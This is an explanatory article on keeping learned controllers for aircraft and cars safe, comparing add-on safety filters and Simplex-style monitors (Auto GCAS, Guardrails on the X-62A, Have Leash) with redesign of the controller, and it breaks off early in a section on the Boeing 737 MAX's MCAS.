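# Add-on safety mechanisms versus redesign of the core controller for learned control systems

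## Learned controllers and two places to fix a safety problem

A learned control system is a machine, such as an aircraft, a car or a robot, whose actions come from a function trained on data. Researchers call this function, usually a neural network, a learned controller or a policy. A learned controller can do its task well almost all of the time but occasionally pick an action that leads to a crash. Engineers can address this problem in two places. They can leave the controller unchanged and attach an add-on mechanism, a second component that watches the controller and overrides it when necessary. Or they can choose core redesign, which means changing the controller, or the machine it steers, so that the unsafe behaviour no longer arises. Many systems combine the two, but effort and evidence are scarce, and engineers argued over where to direct them long before neural networks came into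 use.

### The control loop

Every controller, learned or not, works in a loop. The state of a system is the set of quantities that suffices to predict its behaviour. For a car heading straight at an obstacle, distance and speed are nearly enough. Sensors turn the state into an observation, such as a camera image or a radar return. The controller maps the observation to an action, here an acceleration or a braking command. The dynamics carry the system to its next state, and the loop repeats, often many times a second. *The Safety Filter*, a review of the field by Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), writes the dynamics as a function of the current state, the action and a disturbance. The disturbance represents everything the model leaves out, such as wind, a worn motor or an error in the model itself.

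It is hard to show that a trained policy is safe, partly because nobody wrote down the rule it follows. In reinforcement learning, engineers specify a reward and an algorithm adjusts the network until its actions earn a high reward. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* that a high reward does not formally guarantee what the controller will do. The safety requirement may be short ("do not hit another road user"), but an action can cause a violation many steps later, so checking actions one at a time reveals little about whether the controller meets the requirement.

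Very low failure rates are hard to verify by testing. Commercial aviation treats a failure as "extremely improbable" when its probability is about one in a billion per flight hour (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2021). A billion hours is roughly 114,000 years of continuous flight, and evidence from flying one version of a network does not automatically apply to the next.

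Closed-loop verification is an alternative to testing that tries to prove the controller and the physical system are safe together. A program starts from a set of initial states, computes every state the two could reach over time, and checks whether any of them is a crash. The program can rarely compute the reachable states exactly, so it computes a somewhat larger set that contains them. If this larger set contains no crash, the controller is safe under the model. If it does contain one, the crash may be real or may exist only in the added states, so Kresse and colleagues stress that failing certification does not show a controller is unsafe. For sufficiently general systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching, exact verification is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine in every case whether the system can reach a crash.

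### Not yet crashed and still safe

The failure set is the set of states that the system must never enter, such as a collision. A state outside this set can still be unsafe if the system can no longer avoid failure. For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) whose brakes can slow it by at most 5 m/s² needs v²/(2b) = 400/10 = 40 m to stop, where v is the speed and b the braking limit. If the car is 35 m from a wall and cannot steer around it, it will hit the wall at about 7 m/s even if it brakes fully from that moment.

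For this reason control engineers define a safe set more narrowly, as a set of non-failure states from which some available control can keep the system out of the failure set for ever. A state is lost if the system has not yet failed but no available control can prevent failure, as with the car at 35 m. Which states are lost depends on both the machine and its surroundings. If the same car could brake at 8 m/s², it would stop in 25 m, and 35 m would be safe.

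A robot standing still in an empty spot is in a safe set, because it can stay safe by never moving. The hard part, as Hsu and colleagues note, is finding a safe set large enough to let the machine do its job. The standard method divides the state space into a grid and works backwards from the failures, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and the method becomes impractical at about six. The braking car has only two state variables, but a walking robot has far more than six, so its engineers must accept a smaller safe set, check safety by simulation as the robot moves, or train a network to approximate the safe set's border.

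That last option brings back the original difficulty, because a network that estimates safety is itself learned. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) partly addresses this by training a network to mark out a safe region and then formally verifying that a fixed backup policy keeps the system inside it. The verification applies to a second network that approximates the real dynamics, so whether the proof holds for the real system depends on the accuracy of that approximation.

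### What an add-on consists of

Runtime assurance uses a monitor and a way of intervening to keep an unproved controller safe during operation. The primary controller does the task and normally has command. It may be a network, a conventional program or a human pilot. Hobbs and colleagues describe the add-on as a function that takes the system's state and the action the primary controller requests, and returns the action sent to the machine. That action must keep the system within its safety constraints and, subject to that, stay as close as possible to the request. An add-on that passes safe actions unchanged and alters or replaces unsafe ones is called a safety filter. Computer scientists call the filter a shield when formal methods compute it from a model of the environment and a written safety rule.

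The monitor checks whether the requested action is acceptable. It can evaluate a formula that engineers worked out beforehand, or simulate the next few seconds to check that an escape manoeuvre would still succeed after the action. With simulation, engineers do not have to describe the safe set in advance, but the predictions become less reliable the further ahead they reach.

A decision rule converts the monitor's output into an intervention. The rule may switch control to a backup, which is a simpler controller or manoeuvre that engineers trust to keep the system safe; this arrangement is called the Simplex architecture. It may instead correct the primary controller's action just enough to make it acceptable. A switching rule must also specify when to return control to the primary controller. If it does so as soon as the danger recedes, and the primary controller immediately outputs the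 same action again, control can switch back and forth many times a second, which wears out actuators and alarms passengers. Some designs therefore keep the backup in control until the system meets a separate release condition.

The remaining part is the backup or the corrected action itself. A ground vehicle can brake to a halt, but a fixed-wing aircraft needs a backup such as a circle it can fly indefinitely. According to the survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), an alarm alone does not count as runtime assurance, which also needs a backup and a switching condition.

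### The braking car, worked through

The difference between switching and correcting shows up in one calculation. Let d be the distance to the obstacle and define

h = d − v²/(2b).

This is the distance the car would have to spare if it braked fully from now on. It is positive in safe states, zero at the last moment when braking still works, and negative when it is too late to brake. Hobbs and colleagues derive the same function, up to a constant factor, for an idealised vehicle with a braking limit of one unit.

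In the 1940s the mathematician Nagumo showed what it takes for a system never to leave a region of this kind: wherever h is zero, h must not be falling. That condition says nothing until the car reaches the border, where only full braking will do. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, set out the modern version, which applies throughout the safe set. A function h is a control barrier function if in every state some available action satisfies

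dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the border h may fall quickly. The closer the system comes, the more slowly it may fall, and at the border it may not fall at all. Under mild smoothness conditions, any controller that always obeys the inequality keeps the system in the safe set.

The simplest choice is α(h) = γh, with γ a positive constant. For the car, d shrinks at the rate v and v changes at the rate a, the acceleration, so dh/dt = −v − va/b. Putting this into dh/dt ≥ −γh and solving for a gives

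a ≤ b(γh/v − 1).

Suppose the car is 60 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s, with b = 5 m/s² and γ = 0.5 per second. Then h = 60 − 40 = 20 m, and a ≤ 5 × (0.5 × 20/20 − 1) = −2.5 m/s², so the car must brake at 2.5 m/s² or harder. If the primary controller is already braking at 3 m/s², the filter leaves its command unchanged. If it requests a steady speed, the filter substitutes braking at 2.5 m/s². In machines with several actuators, the filter solves a small optimisation problem, called a quadratic program, to find the permitted action nearest to the requested one.

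A switching rule does nothing at 60 m. It applies full braking only when h has fallen almost to zero. The table compares the two for a car still travelling at 20 m/s when it reaches each distance.

| Distance | h | Barrier filter (γ = 0.5 per second) | Switching rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 m | permits acceleration up to 2.5 m/s² | no change |
| 80 m | 40 m | permits no acceleration | no change |
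| 60 m | 20 m | requires braking of 2.5 m/s² | no change |
| 45 m | 5 m | requires braking of 4.4 m/s² | no change |
| 40 m | 0 m | requires braking of 5 m/s² | full braking, 5 m/s² |
| 35 m | −5 m | requires 5.6 m/s², beyond the brakes | full braking, then a collision |

If the car starts 60 m from the wall and the primary controller keeps requesting a steady speed, the switching rule lets the car continue for one second and then brakes at the limit for four, stopping it at the wall. The barrier filter brakes at 2.5 m/s² immediately and builds up to a little under 4, so the ride is gentler and some braking stays in reserve. Its drawback is that it interferes earlier. In practice the switching rule needs a margin too, because with ten checks a second the car travels 2 m between checks.

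The constant γ sets how early the filter intervenes. With γ = 2 per second, the car could hold its speed until 50 m from the obstacle, close to what the switch allows. With γ = 0.1 per second, it would have to start slowing at 240 m, so early that most drivers would think the car was faulty. Both settings prevent a collision. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) applied the method to adaptive cruise control and lane keeping, with actuator limits.

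### Changing the core

Core redesign covers several different activities. The most familiar is retraining, either with a penalty in the reward for unsafe behaviour or with examples of the situation that went wrong. Retraining needs no new hardware and can remove an unsafe behaviour entirely. But a penalty only discourages unsafe behaviour, and Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026) observe in *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers* that penalty methods typically give no hard guarantee, especially in conditions unlike the training data. Retraining also adjusts the whole network, so improving the controller's behaviour in one situation can worsen it in another that it used to handle well.

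A firmer approach builds the constraint into the network. Zhao and colleagues train their controller with a final layer that moves any forbidden output to a permitted one. During this training, the network also learns a state-dependent version of the term that γ fixes in the braking example, where a separate filter would use one hand-tuned value. In simulations of a very simple system, their controllers met every constraint at the lowest average cost. An ordinary network trained with penalties broke some of the constraints, and a separate filter with fixed settings met them all but had a higher average cost and took longer to run. The method's designers ran these simulations themselves. The guarantee also depends on someone supplying a valid barrier function, as it does for a filter. The final layer is mathematically doing the same job as a filter, and the gain comes from training the rest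 of the network together with it.

Repair changes the controller only where verification has found a problem. The procedure of Kresse and colleagues applies to controllers that divide the state space into a finite number of cells and take one fixed action in each. A verifier follows sets of states forward until some of them reach a failure. The procedure then looks for a different action there. If none helps, it steps back in time and tries again, now requiring safety over a longer period. For the braking car, it would start from the crash, find that no action helps at 35 m, and keep stepping back until it reached a cell where braking still prevents the crash. It would then change only that cell's action. The procedure succeeded on three benchmark tasks, including adaptive cruise control. When it finds no safe continuation, it reports that the outcome is unknown.

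Proving a controller safe does not change it, but wanting a proof affects which controller engineers build. They may prefer a smaller network, or one with a finite number of cells, because a verifier can handle it. Some proofs use a barrier certificate, a function whose properties show that one fixed controller never reaches the failure set.

Finally, engineers can change the physical system. If the car cannot exceed 15 m/s, its stopping distance falls from 40 m to 22.5 m, so if it brakes 35 m from the wall, it stops with 12.5 m to spare. This does not require improving any network, but every journey takes longer.

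### Removing a hazard or controlling it

Chemical engineers had a version of this argument in the 1970s. In 1978, four years after the explosion at the Flixborough chemical works in England, the British engineer Trevor Kletz published "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". Plants of the time held large stocks of dangerous material and relied on protective equipment to contain it. Kletz argued that designers should first ask whether the plant needed the material at all. In his approach, called inherently safer design, engineers keep less of a dangerous substance on site, replace it with a milder one, use it in a weaker form or at lower pressure, and simplify the plant so that fewer things can go wrong. This is best done early, because changes cost more once the design has settled.

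Protective systems leave the hazard in place and are meant to keep it from causing harm. In a modern plant, a safety instrumented system has its own sensors, a logic unit that compares their readings with preset limits, and valves or switches that bring the process to a safe state. These parts closely resemble the monitor, decision rule and backup in a controller's add-on. Engineers keep the system separate from the ordinary process control so that one fault cannot disable both. It must act within the time the process allows before an accident.

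The parallel with learned controllers is imperfect. A car's speed is both the hazard and the reason for having a car, so nobody can design it out entirely. Retraining a network still leaves a heavy vehicle moving at 20 m/s, and only the speed cap and the better brakes reduce danger in Kletz's sense. But his suspicion of safety that depends on extra equipment working when it is needed does carry over.

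Hobbs and colleagues argue for add-ons because engineers can verify a small mechanism whose only job is safety far more easily than a large controller that pursues many goals. Engineers also don't need to repeat that verification when the primary controller changes, which matters for software that developers update often. But Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that an add-on increases cost and complexity, introduces more components that can fail, and gives an attacker another way in. They advise against an add-on where a simple controller would meet the requirements, or where engineers can verify the primary controller exhaustively. They also don't think having an add-on justifies running a primary controller in which nobody has any confidence.

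Advocates of redesign reply that a filter added to a finished network corrects it too often and too bluntly. Kresse and colleagues add that blocking the last unsafe action can come too late, since the mistake may have happened many steps earlier. This second objection is decisive against a filter that looks one step ahead for a crash, but it doesn't apply to one that uses h, because h already accounts for the stopping distance. However, engineers must first work out h, and for a machine with dozens of state variables that may be as hard as repairing the controller. The practical disagreement is largely about which of these two tasks engineers can actually carry out.

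### Four questions for any particular system

The better choice in that disagreement depends on the machine, and first on whether it can still recover when the safeguard acts. The braking car usually can, because standing still is usually safe. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, and a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway may have exchanged one danger for another.

The filter's independence from the primary controller matters as much. If the car's camera reports an obstacle at 90 m when it is at 60 m, the controller will drive too fast. A filter fed by the same camera will compute h as 50 m and let the car accelerate when it should brake. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault or circumstance defeats both the controller and its safeguard. A separate radar would help if the cause of the camera's error does not also affect the radar.

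Interventions also have drawbacks, even when each one is harmless. Hsu and colleagues prove that an ideal filter would not reduce performance any more than safety requires, but nobody can compute one for most robots. Real filters interfere more than they need to, and people switch off equipment that keeps interrupting them. *Towards Safe World Models* therefore recommends that researchers report false alarms and task success alongside safety, and notes that frequent unnecessary stopping does not resolve the conflict between safety and task success.

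The word "safe" may refer to a theorem about a simplified model, a guarantee that holds for every disturbance up to a stated size, a probability, or a run of successful trials on hardware. The survey argues that these should not share one label. Someone also needs to check the add-on itself, rather than leaving that to another add-on. The braking filter's proof, for example, assumes that b is 5 m/s². On a wet road where the tyres can manage only 3 m/s², the car needs 67 m to stop. At 60 m, the filter still computes 20 m to spare and requires only gentle braking, although a collision is already unavoidable.

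## The F-16: an automatic override added to an unchanged controller

Since late 2014 the US Air Force has flown F-16 fighters with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), an add-on that takes control from the pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up its nose, and the pilot then resumes control. The primary controller is the pilot, whom engineers can train but cannot redesign. Engineers have since applied the same arrangement to neural networks, often on an F-16 or a simulation of one.

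### Auto GCAS

The system is designed to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground. This can happen when a fighter pilot faints during a hard turn, loses track of which way is up, or concentrates too long on a target. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes account for 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths. The company developed the system with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory.

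The system has three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and prevent collisions. The first means that an automatic recovery must not injure the pilot or damage the aircraft. For the second, Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the Air Force's fighter units, specifies that the system should activate only when necessary to prevent a ground collision.

This order suits the way fighter pilots work. They fly close to the ground on purpose, and a system that pulled up whenever a crash was merely possible would disrupt ordinary training. Pilots can override Auto GCAS, and they would have good reason to do so if it kept interrupting them. The order also means that designers must accept failing to prevent a few crashes if the alternative is a recovery that could break the aircraft.

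To meet the second requirement, the system has to act as late as it safely can. Its monitor uses navigation data, a model of the aircraft's performance and an onboard digital terrain map to predict whether a collision is imminent. If so, it commands a roll to wings-level and a 5 g pull-up, in which the wings produce five times the lift of level flight. The monitor must allow for the height the aircraft will lose during the recovery.

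A simplified calculation shows roughly how much height a recovery uses. Suppose an F-16 is diving at 30 degrees at 250 m/s (900 km/h) and needs 1.5 seconds to roll upright and begin a 5 g pull. Descending at 125 m/s, it loses about 190 m before the pull starts. Gravity cancels roughly 1 g of the pull, and the remaining 4 g bends the flight path into an arc with a radius of v²/(4g), or about 1,600 m. The aircraft loses another 1,600 × (1 − cos 30°), or about 210 m, along that arc, so the whole recovery uses about 400 m (1,300 feet). A 60-degree dive at the same speed would use about 1,100 m (3,700 feet), so a fixed minimum height would be too low for steep dives or too high for shallow ones.

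Popular Science described two cases in which a pilot fainted over a test range in Nevada. The system engaged at about 2,600 feet above the ground in one case and about 4,000 feet in the other. Both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped complete the recovery.

Lockheed Martin's undated page credits the system with 12 saves, involving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, also undated, gives a lower count of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’*, a report by the news site EurAsian Times, adds three F-22s to the 12 F-16s. For each save, the Air Force judged that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed, which is easy to accept when the pilot was unconscious in a dive. The counts do not show how often the system pulled up unnecessarily or failed to prevent a crash.

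The laboratory also estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of F-16 deaths from controlled flight into terrain. If these make up 75 percent of all F-16 pilot deaths, the system could prevent about 74 percent of the total. The US Navy plans to install Auto GCAS too, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

An add-on is unusually well suited to preventing collisions with the ground. The failure is easy to define, and the terrain does not move, so the monitor can use a map instead of a camera. A single manoeuvre nearly always works, because the sky above a diving aircraft is usually empty. The pilot's error is also easy to detect, since no pilot has a reason to continue towards the ground once the last chance to pull up has come. Few of these advantages apply to collisions with other aircraft, because the other aircraft moves and may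 turn the same way. Lockheed Martin and the US government built a separate system for that case, called Auto ACAS.

### Simplex: a proved controller in reserve

Auto GCAS resembles the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. Simplex has a primary "advanced controller" that nobody has proved safe and a backup "baseline controller" that engineers have proved keeps the system safe from every state in a known region. A decision module switches between the two.

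In each control cycle, the decision module calculates where the advanced controller could take the system before the next check. If the baseline controller could still recover from there, the advanced controller remains active. If not, the module switches to the baseline controller while recovery is still possible.

The proof covers the baseline controller, the decision module and the physical system, but not the advanced controller. Neural Simplex, a later variant, can therefore retrain the advanced controller during operation.

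The hard part is proving the baseline controller safe. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that engineers can compute a baseline controller and its switching condition together if the system's equations and limits are all linear. No direct method exists for nonlinear systems such as aircraft.

### Checking the backup during operation

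Mehmood and colleagues remove the need for an advance proof of the baseline controller. In their Black-Box Simplex architecture, neither controller has a proof, and the decision module checks a specific escape plan in every cycle:

1. The advanced controller proposes its next command.
2. The baseline controller adds a sequence of further commands that should bring the system from there to safety.
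3. The decision module simulates the whole sequence. It accepts the plan only if every state along the way is acceptable and the system would stay safe if it repeated the last command for ever.
4. If the module accepts the plan, it stores it and carries out the first command, which is the advanced controller's own. If the plan is unsafe, or the simulation takes too long, the module carries out the next command from the plan it stored earlier.

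The safety proof works by induction. The system starts with a stored plan that keeps it safe forever, and the module replaces that plan only with another that does the same. Every command comes from the stored plan, so the system never enters a failure state, whatever the two controllers produce.

If the baseline controller finds no safe plan, the advanced controller loses command, and the system follows the old plan until the decision module accepts a new one. The system remains safe but may stop doing its task; for example, a car might pull over or an aircraft might fly in circles. A decision module that rejected every plan would satisfy the safety theorem but be useless. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, which says when the advanced controller always keeps command. The baseline controller must find a safe plan whenever one exists, and the module must accept every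 safe plan. Real components don't fully meet either condition, and each failure to do so interrupts the advanced controller unnecessarily.

The safety guarantee fails if the system starts without a safe plan or if the simulation does not match the real machine. When a system's behaviour is uncertain, the module has to compute every state the plan could lead to, which takes longer than simulating a single path. This computation took about two milliseconds for seven simple simulated robots with 28 state variables in total.

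Mehmood and colleagues also tested the design on simulated F-16s with 16 state variables each. The aircraft started evenly spaced around a circle, and the advanced controller flew each one straight across, towards a collision in the middle. The baseline controller consisted of neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks were meant for encounters between two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two come within 175 feet of each other, below the 500-foot threshold for a near collision. The decision module, which required 1,500 feet of separation, kept them at least 1,602 feet apart.

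With four aircraft, the networks were safe on their own but turned the aircraft much further than necessary, keeping them at least 5,342 feet apart. Black-Box Simplex reduced the minimum separation to 1,600 feet, so the aircraft stayed closer to their intended paths. With 15 aircraft, the networks allowed a collision, while Black-Box Simplex kept the aircraft at least 1,500.5 feet apart.

That last result exceeds the module's required distance by half a foot. The module could work so close to its limit because it used the same equations that governed the simulated aircraft. Real aircraft would deviate from the model by far more than half a foot, so engineers would have to increase the required distance or compute sets of possible paths. Mehmood and colleagues doubt that an existing tool for computing such sets could handle the 240 state variables of the 15-aircraft case.

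### Guardrails: blending the pilot with the backup

Auto GCAS and Simplex switch abruptly from one controller to another. This is acceptable in a rare emergency, but it would disrupt a pilot or a learned controller that has to work close to a limit for minutes at a time. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe an add-on called Guardrails that mixes the two controllers' commands and shifts the mixture gradually. They tested it on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to try out new flight-control software.

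Guardrails starts from a backup controller and a backup set, a small set of states in which the backup controller is known to keep the aircraft safe. To keep the aircraft behind a geofence, a boundary in the air that it must not cross, the backup controller turns it through 180 degrees in level flight. The backup set contains the states in which the aircraft has completed the turn.

This set alone would be far too restrictive, because an aircraft confined to it could never fly towards the fence. Guardrails enlarges it by simulation. At each moment, it predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the backup manoeuvre began immediately, and it computes

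h_I(x) = min{ h_b(x_T), the smallest h(x_θ) for θ between 0 and T }.

Here x is the current state, and x_θ is the predicted state after θ seconds of the manoeuvre. The function h measures the margin to the nearest limit, and h_b is non-negative when the aircraft is in the backup set. If h_I is non-negative, the manoeuvre would keep the aircraft within every limit along the way and bring it into the backup set within T seconds. These states form a safe set. The formula d − v²/(2b) for the braking car gives similar information, but the car's escape is simple enough to work out by hand.

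The radius of the turn is v²/(g tan φ), where φ is the bank angle. At 200 m/s and a bank of 60 degrees, the radius is about 2.4 km, so an aircraft flying straight at the fence must start turning at least that far away, plus the distance it covers while rolling into the turn.

Guardrails then combines the two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, with λ = e^(−β·max(0, h_I)).

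The blending parameter λ rises from almost 0 far from the limits, where the pilot has full control, to 1 at the border of the safe set, where the backup has full control. The constant β sets how late control shifts to the backup. Singletary and colleagues can prove that, under their model of the aircraft, the blended controller always keeps the aircraft in the safe set, because the backup controller does so and acts alone at the border.

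The following table compares blending with switching, using invented numbers. The pilot commands a roll of 60 degrees per second towards the fence, and the backup commands 20 degrees per second the other way. The margin h_I is in seconds, and β is 0.5 per second.

| Margin h_I | λ | Blended roll rate | Switching rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 0.01 | 59 to 60°/s towards the fence | 60°/s towards the fence |
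| 4 s | 0.14 | 49°/s towards the fence | 60°/s towards the fence |
| 2 s | 0.37 | 31°/s towards the fence | 60°/s towards the fence |
| 1 s | 0.61 | 11°/s towards the fence | 60°/s towards the fence |
| 0 s | 1 | 20°/s away from the fence | 20°/s away from the fence |

The barrier filter in the braking example also intervened gradually, but it selected the permitted action closest to the request. Doing that here would require calculating how small changes in the current state alter the entire simulated path, which takes a lot of computation for a model with many state variables. Blending avoids this calculation but is less precise, because λ depends only on the aircraft's state and not on the pilot's command. Near a limit, Guardrails therefore briefly weakens even a command that leads away from danger. This caused little restriction in the tests because λ fell quickly once the aircraft began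 to move away from a limit.

### Fourteen test points with a human pilot

The tests covered 14 test points in five flights from Edwards Air Force Base between 9 and 20 September 2024. A human pilot flew all of them. The X-62A can fly under a learned controller, but none was used, so the tests are not direct evidence of how Guardrails would perform with one. The pilot was a demanding substitute, deliberately trying to break the limits, but a learned controller could still produce patterns of commands that no human pilot would, such as very rapid reversals.

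In the first type of test, the pilot pulled hard on the stick against a limit on load factor, the g-force that the pilot feels. Guardrails restricted the commanded load factor to between 0.2 and 4 g without simulating an escape. The measured load factor went past the limits by fractions of a g because the aircraft's response was more complicated than in the model.

For the altitude tests, the engineers set a floor at 18,700 feet and a ceiling at 22,700 feet. The pilot started just below 21,000 feet and tried to push the aircraft through the ceiling, then through the floor. The aircraft stayed between them, and λ never reached 1, so the pilot always kept some control. But the aircraft bobbed gently up and down while the pilot pushed against a limit. Each time it neared the limit, the backup gained influence and moved it away, and then the pilot regained influence and moved it back.

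In the geofence test, the pilot flew straight at the boundary. Guardrails gradually banked the aircraft until it flew parallel to the boundary. The pilot then spent about 25 seconds commanding aggressive rolls towards the forbidden side, but these had little effect because λ was close to 1, and the aircraft did not cross.

The last tests combined limits. In one, the pilot approached the fence while descending towards the floor, and Guardrails banked the aircraft to 75 degrees to keep it away from the boundary. A level turn at that angle requires 1/cos 75°, or about 3.9 g, which is nearly all of the 4 g that the load-factor limit allowed. A faster approach could have required a tighter turn than the limit allowed, so Guardrails has to assess the limits together and early. In another test, the pilot repeatedly tried to break the fence, floor and load-factor limits for ten minutes. Guardrails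 kept the aircraft within the fence and above the floor each time, but the load factor again exceeded its limits slightly.

Singletary and colleagues count all 14 test points as successes, including those in which the measured load factor exceeded its limit. They propose either adding a margin to the commanded limit or using a better model of the actuators. They are reporting on a system they developed, and Singletary heads 3Laws, a company that turns this research into commercial products.

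The developers also report that Guardrails sometimes intervened too early, especially above the altitude floor. A different blending function could reduce the bobbing, but it would take more control from the pilot near the limit. The model treats the aircraft as a point and ignores wind and changes in airspeed. Omitting airspeed mattered because the aircraft lost speed rapidly in some tests, and no limit in Guardrails covered this. The developers suggest adding limits on pitch and on angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The proof covers only the limits that engineers have written down, and an aircraft can stay within all of them and still be in danger.

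### Learned controllers on the same aircraft

Learned controllers had already flown the X-62A by then. DARPA, the US military's research agency, used the aircraft in its Air Combat Evolution programme in 2022 and 2023, and controllers trained by reinforcement learning eventually flew it in practice dogfights against a crewed F-16. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights.

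Engineers could not have produced a new safety proof every time the learned controllers changed, so they relied on protections that stayed in place. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) describes how the X-62A restricts experimental software to part of the F-16's normal range of speeds, angles and loads. A monitor watches quantities such as angle of attack, roll rate and g-force. If one of them passes its limit, the monitor disconnects the experimental controller, restores the ordinary F-16 flight controls and gives command to a safety pilot on board. The experimental limits are tighter than the aircraft's real limits, which gives the pilot room to recover.

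The safety pilot could also disconnect the learned controller at any time. This covered dangers that the monitor did not measure, such as an approaching aircraft or a manoeuvre that broke the rules of the exercise. DARPA reported that the pilots did not need to do so during the dogfights. That is encouraging evidence for these encounters, but 21 flights are far too few to establish a very low failure rate. The arrangement also depended on a trained person being ready to take over, and an uncrewed aircraft would not have one on board.

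The programme combined the two approaches. The team kept redesigning the core controller, and the protections around it let them test each version in flight. Without those protections, each change would have required much more evidence before the next flight.

### Have Leash: hazards that the add-on brings in

Hobbs and colleagues examined what could go wrong in Have Leash, a flight test still being planned. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning would steer a wingman aircraft into formation with a crewed lead aircraft. A filter would keep the wingman at a safe distance from the lead and inside a geofence. The test aircraft's own monitor would check the flight limits, and a safety pilot would watch everything else.

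The planned filter would use control barrier functions. Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024), in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, developed a similar filter, meant to supervise any flight controller, including a learned one. In their simulations, it kept the aircraft from hitting others while also keeping it from crossing a geofence. The barrier function needed careful design, because a poor choice fails to use the aircraft's full ability to escape by accelerating, pitching and rolling.

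That filter's guarantee assumes that the aircraft can carry out any command, however large. Molnar and colleagues tuned their simulations to keep the commands reasonable, and they note that simply capping commands at the aircraft's real limits would invalidate the guarantee. Guardrails handles this better because it simulates a manoeuvre that respects those limits.

The Have Leash analysis uses Systems Theoretic Process Analysis, a method in which analysts list the accidents they want to prevent and diagram every signal that passes between people and machines. For each signal, they work out what would happen if it were wrong, missing, early or late. The hazards include coming too close to another aircraft, losing control, leaving the permitted airspace and manoeuvring violently enough to harm the pilot or the aircraft. They also include failing to record data or carry out the planned test,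 because repeating a flight exposes the crew to more risk.

Applying the method to the filter revealed many ways the add-on could itself cause one of these hazards. The table lists some of them.

| Fault in or around the filter | Possible result | Proposed precaution |
|---|---|---|
| A position report for one of the aircraft is wrong | The filter issues an unsafe command | The filter checks whether its inputs are plausible and alerts the pilot |
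| An operator enters the wrong geofence or separation distance | The filter protects the wrong boundary | The interface shows units clearly and checks the values |
| The filter sends a speed in feet per second to a system that expects knots | The aircraft flies at the wrong speed | Both components use the same units and format |
| The calculation takes too long | The correction arrives too late | The calculation must finish well within its time slot |
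| The crew restarts the filter when the aircraft is already too close | The filter may find no safe command | The interface warns the crew before the restart |
| The filter steers into the lead's jet wash, the turbulent air behind its engine | The wingman loses control | The safety pilot watches for it |

Some of these faults are simple but serious. For example, a system that read a command of 500 feet per second (about 300 knots) as 500 knots would fly the aircraft much too fast. The precaution against jet wash is weaker than the others because the filter has no information about jet wash, so a command that correctly avoids the lead aircraft could still take the wingman into its jet wash.

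The protections can also interfere with one another. If the filter's escape manoeuvre exceeds the limits of the test aircraft's monitor, the monitor will disconnect the filter during the escape, and the safety pilot will have to take over an aircraft already close to a collision. According to the analysis, the filter must therefore work entirely within the monitor's limits. The analysis does not specify how far the filter should stay from those limits to avoid ending too many tests early.

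The network, the filter and the monitor would all receive position and motion data from the same aircraft systems, so a faulty sensor could give all three wrong data. Only the safety pilot would have an independent source of information, the view through the window. The plan therefore restricts the test to daylight and clear weather and requires the pilot to intervene if the lead aircraft is out of sight for too long.

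Finally, Hobbs and colleagues ask for changes to the network as well. They list several preferences that the filter would not enforce, such as staying behind and below the lead aircraft at close range and approaching it smoothly. Breaking one of these briefly may be harmless, but the risk grows the longer it continues. They recommend either penalizing the network during training for breaking these preferences or exceeding the monitor's limits, or training it with the filter active. In flight, the safety pilot would decide when a breach had become dangerous.

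## The Boeing 737 MAX: an added function that became the hazard

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX was conventional software that followed fixed rules, and nothing in the airliner's flight controls was learned from data. MCAS is relevant to learned controllers because it is the best documented case of a manufacturer adding a control function instead of changing an aircraft's shape. False sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

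### Larger engines and a lighter control column

The 737 MAX is the fourth generation of an airliner first certified in 1967. Its engines are larger than those of its predecessor, the 737 NG, and Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. At a high angle of attack, the engine casings produce lift ahead of the aircraft's centre of gravity, which helps to raise the nose.

Pilots feel the effect through the control column. As an aircraft approaches a stall, in which the wing loses much of its lift, raising the nose further should take a firm pull. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's summary of its review of the aircraft (FAA, 2020), the column of a MAX without MCAS would feel lighter than the rules allow near a stall and in hard turns. Airliners do not normally fly in these conditions, and tests after the accidents showed that the aircraft's basic stall behaviour met the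 rules with MCAS off. MCAS therefore solved a narrow problem, although the aircraft could not be certified without some solution.

Boeing extended the Speed Trim System, existing software that moved the horizontal stabiliser during manual flight. Boeing could in principle have changed the airframe instead, for example with a larger tail, but that would have been a substantial structural change to an aircraft it wanted to feel the same to pilots as the 737 NG.

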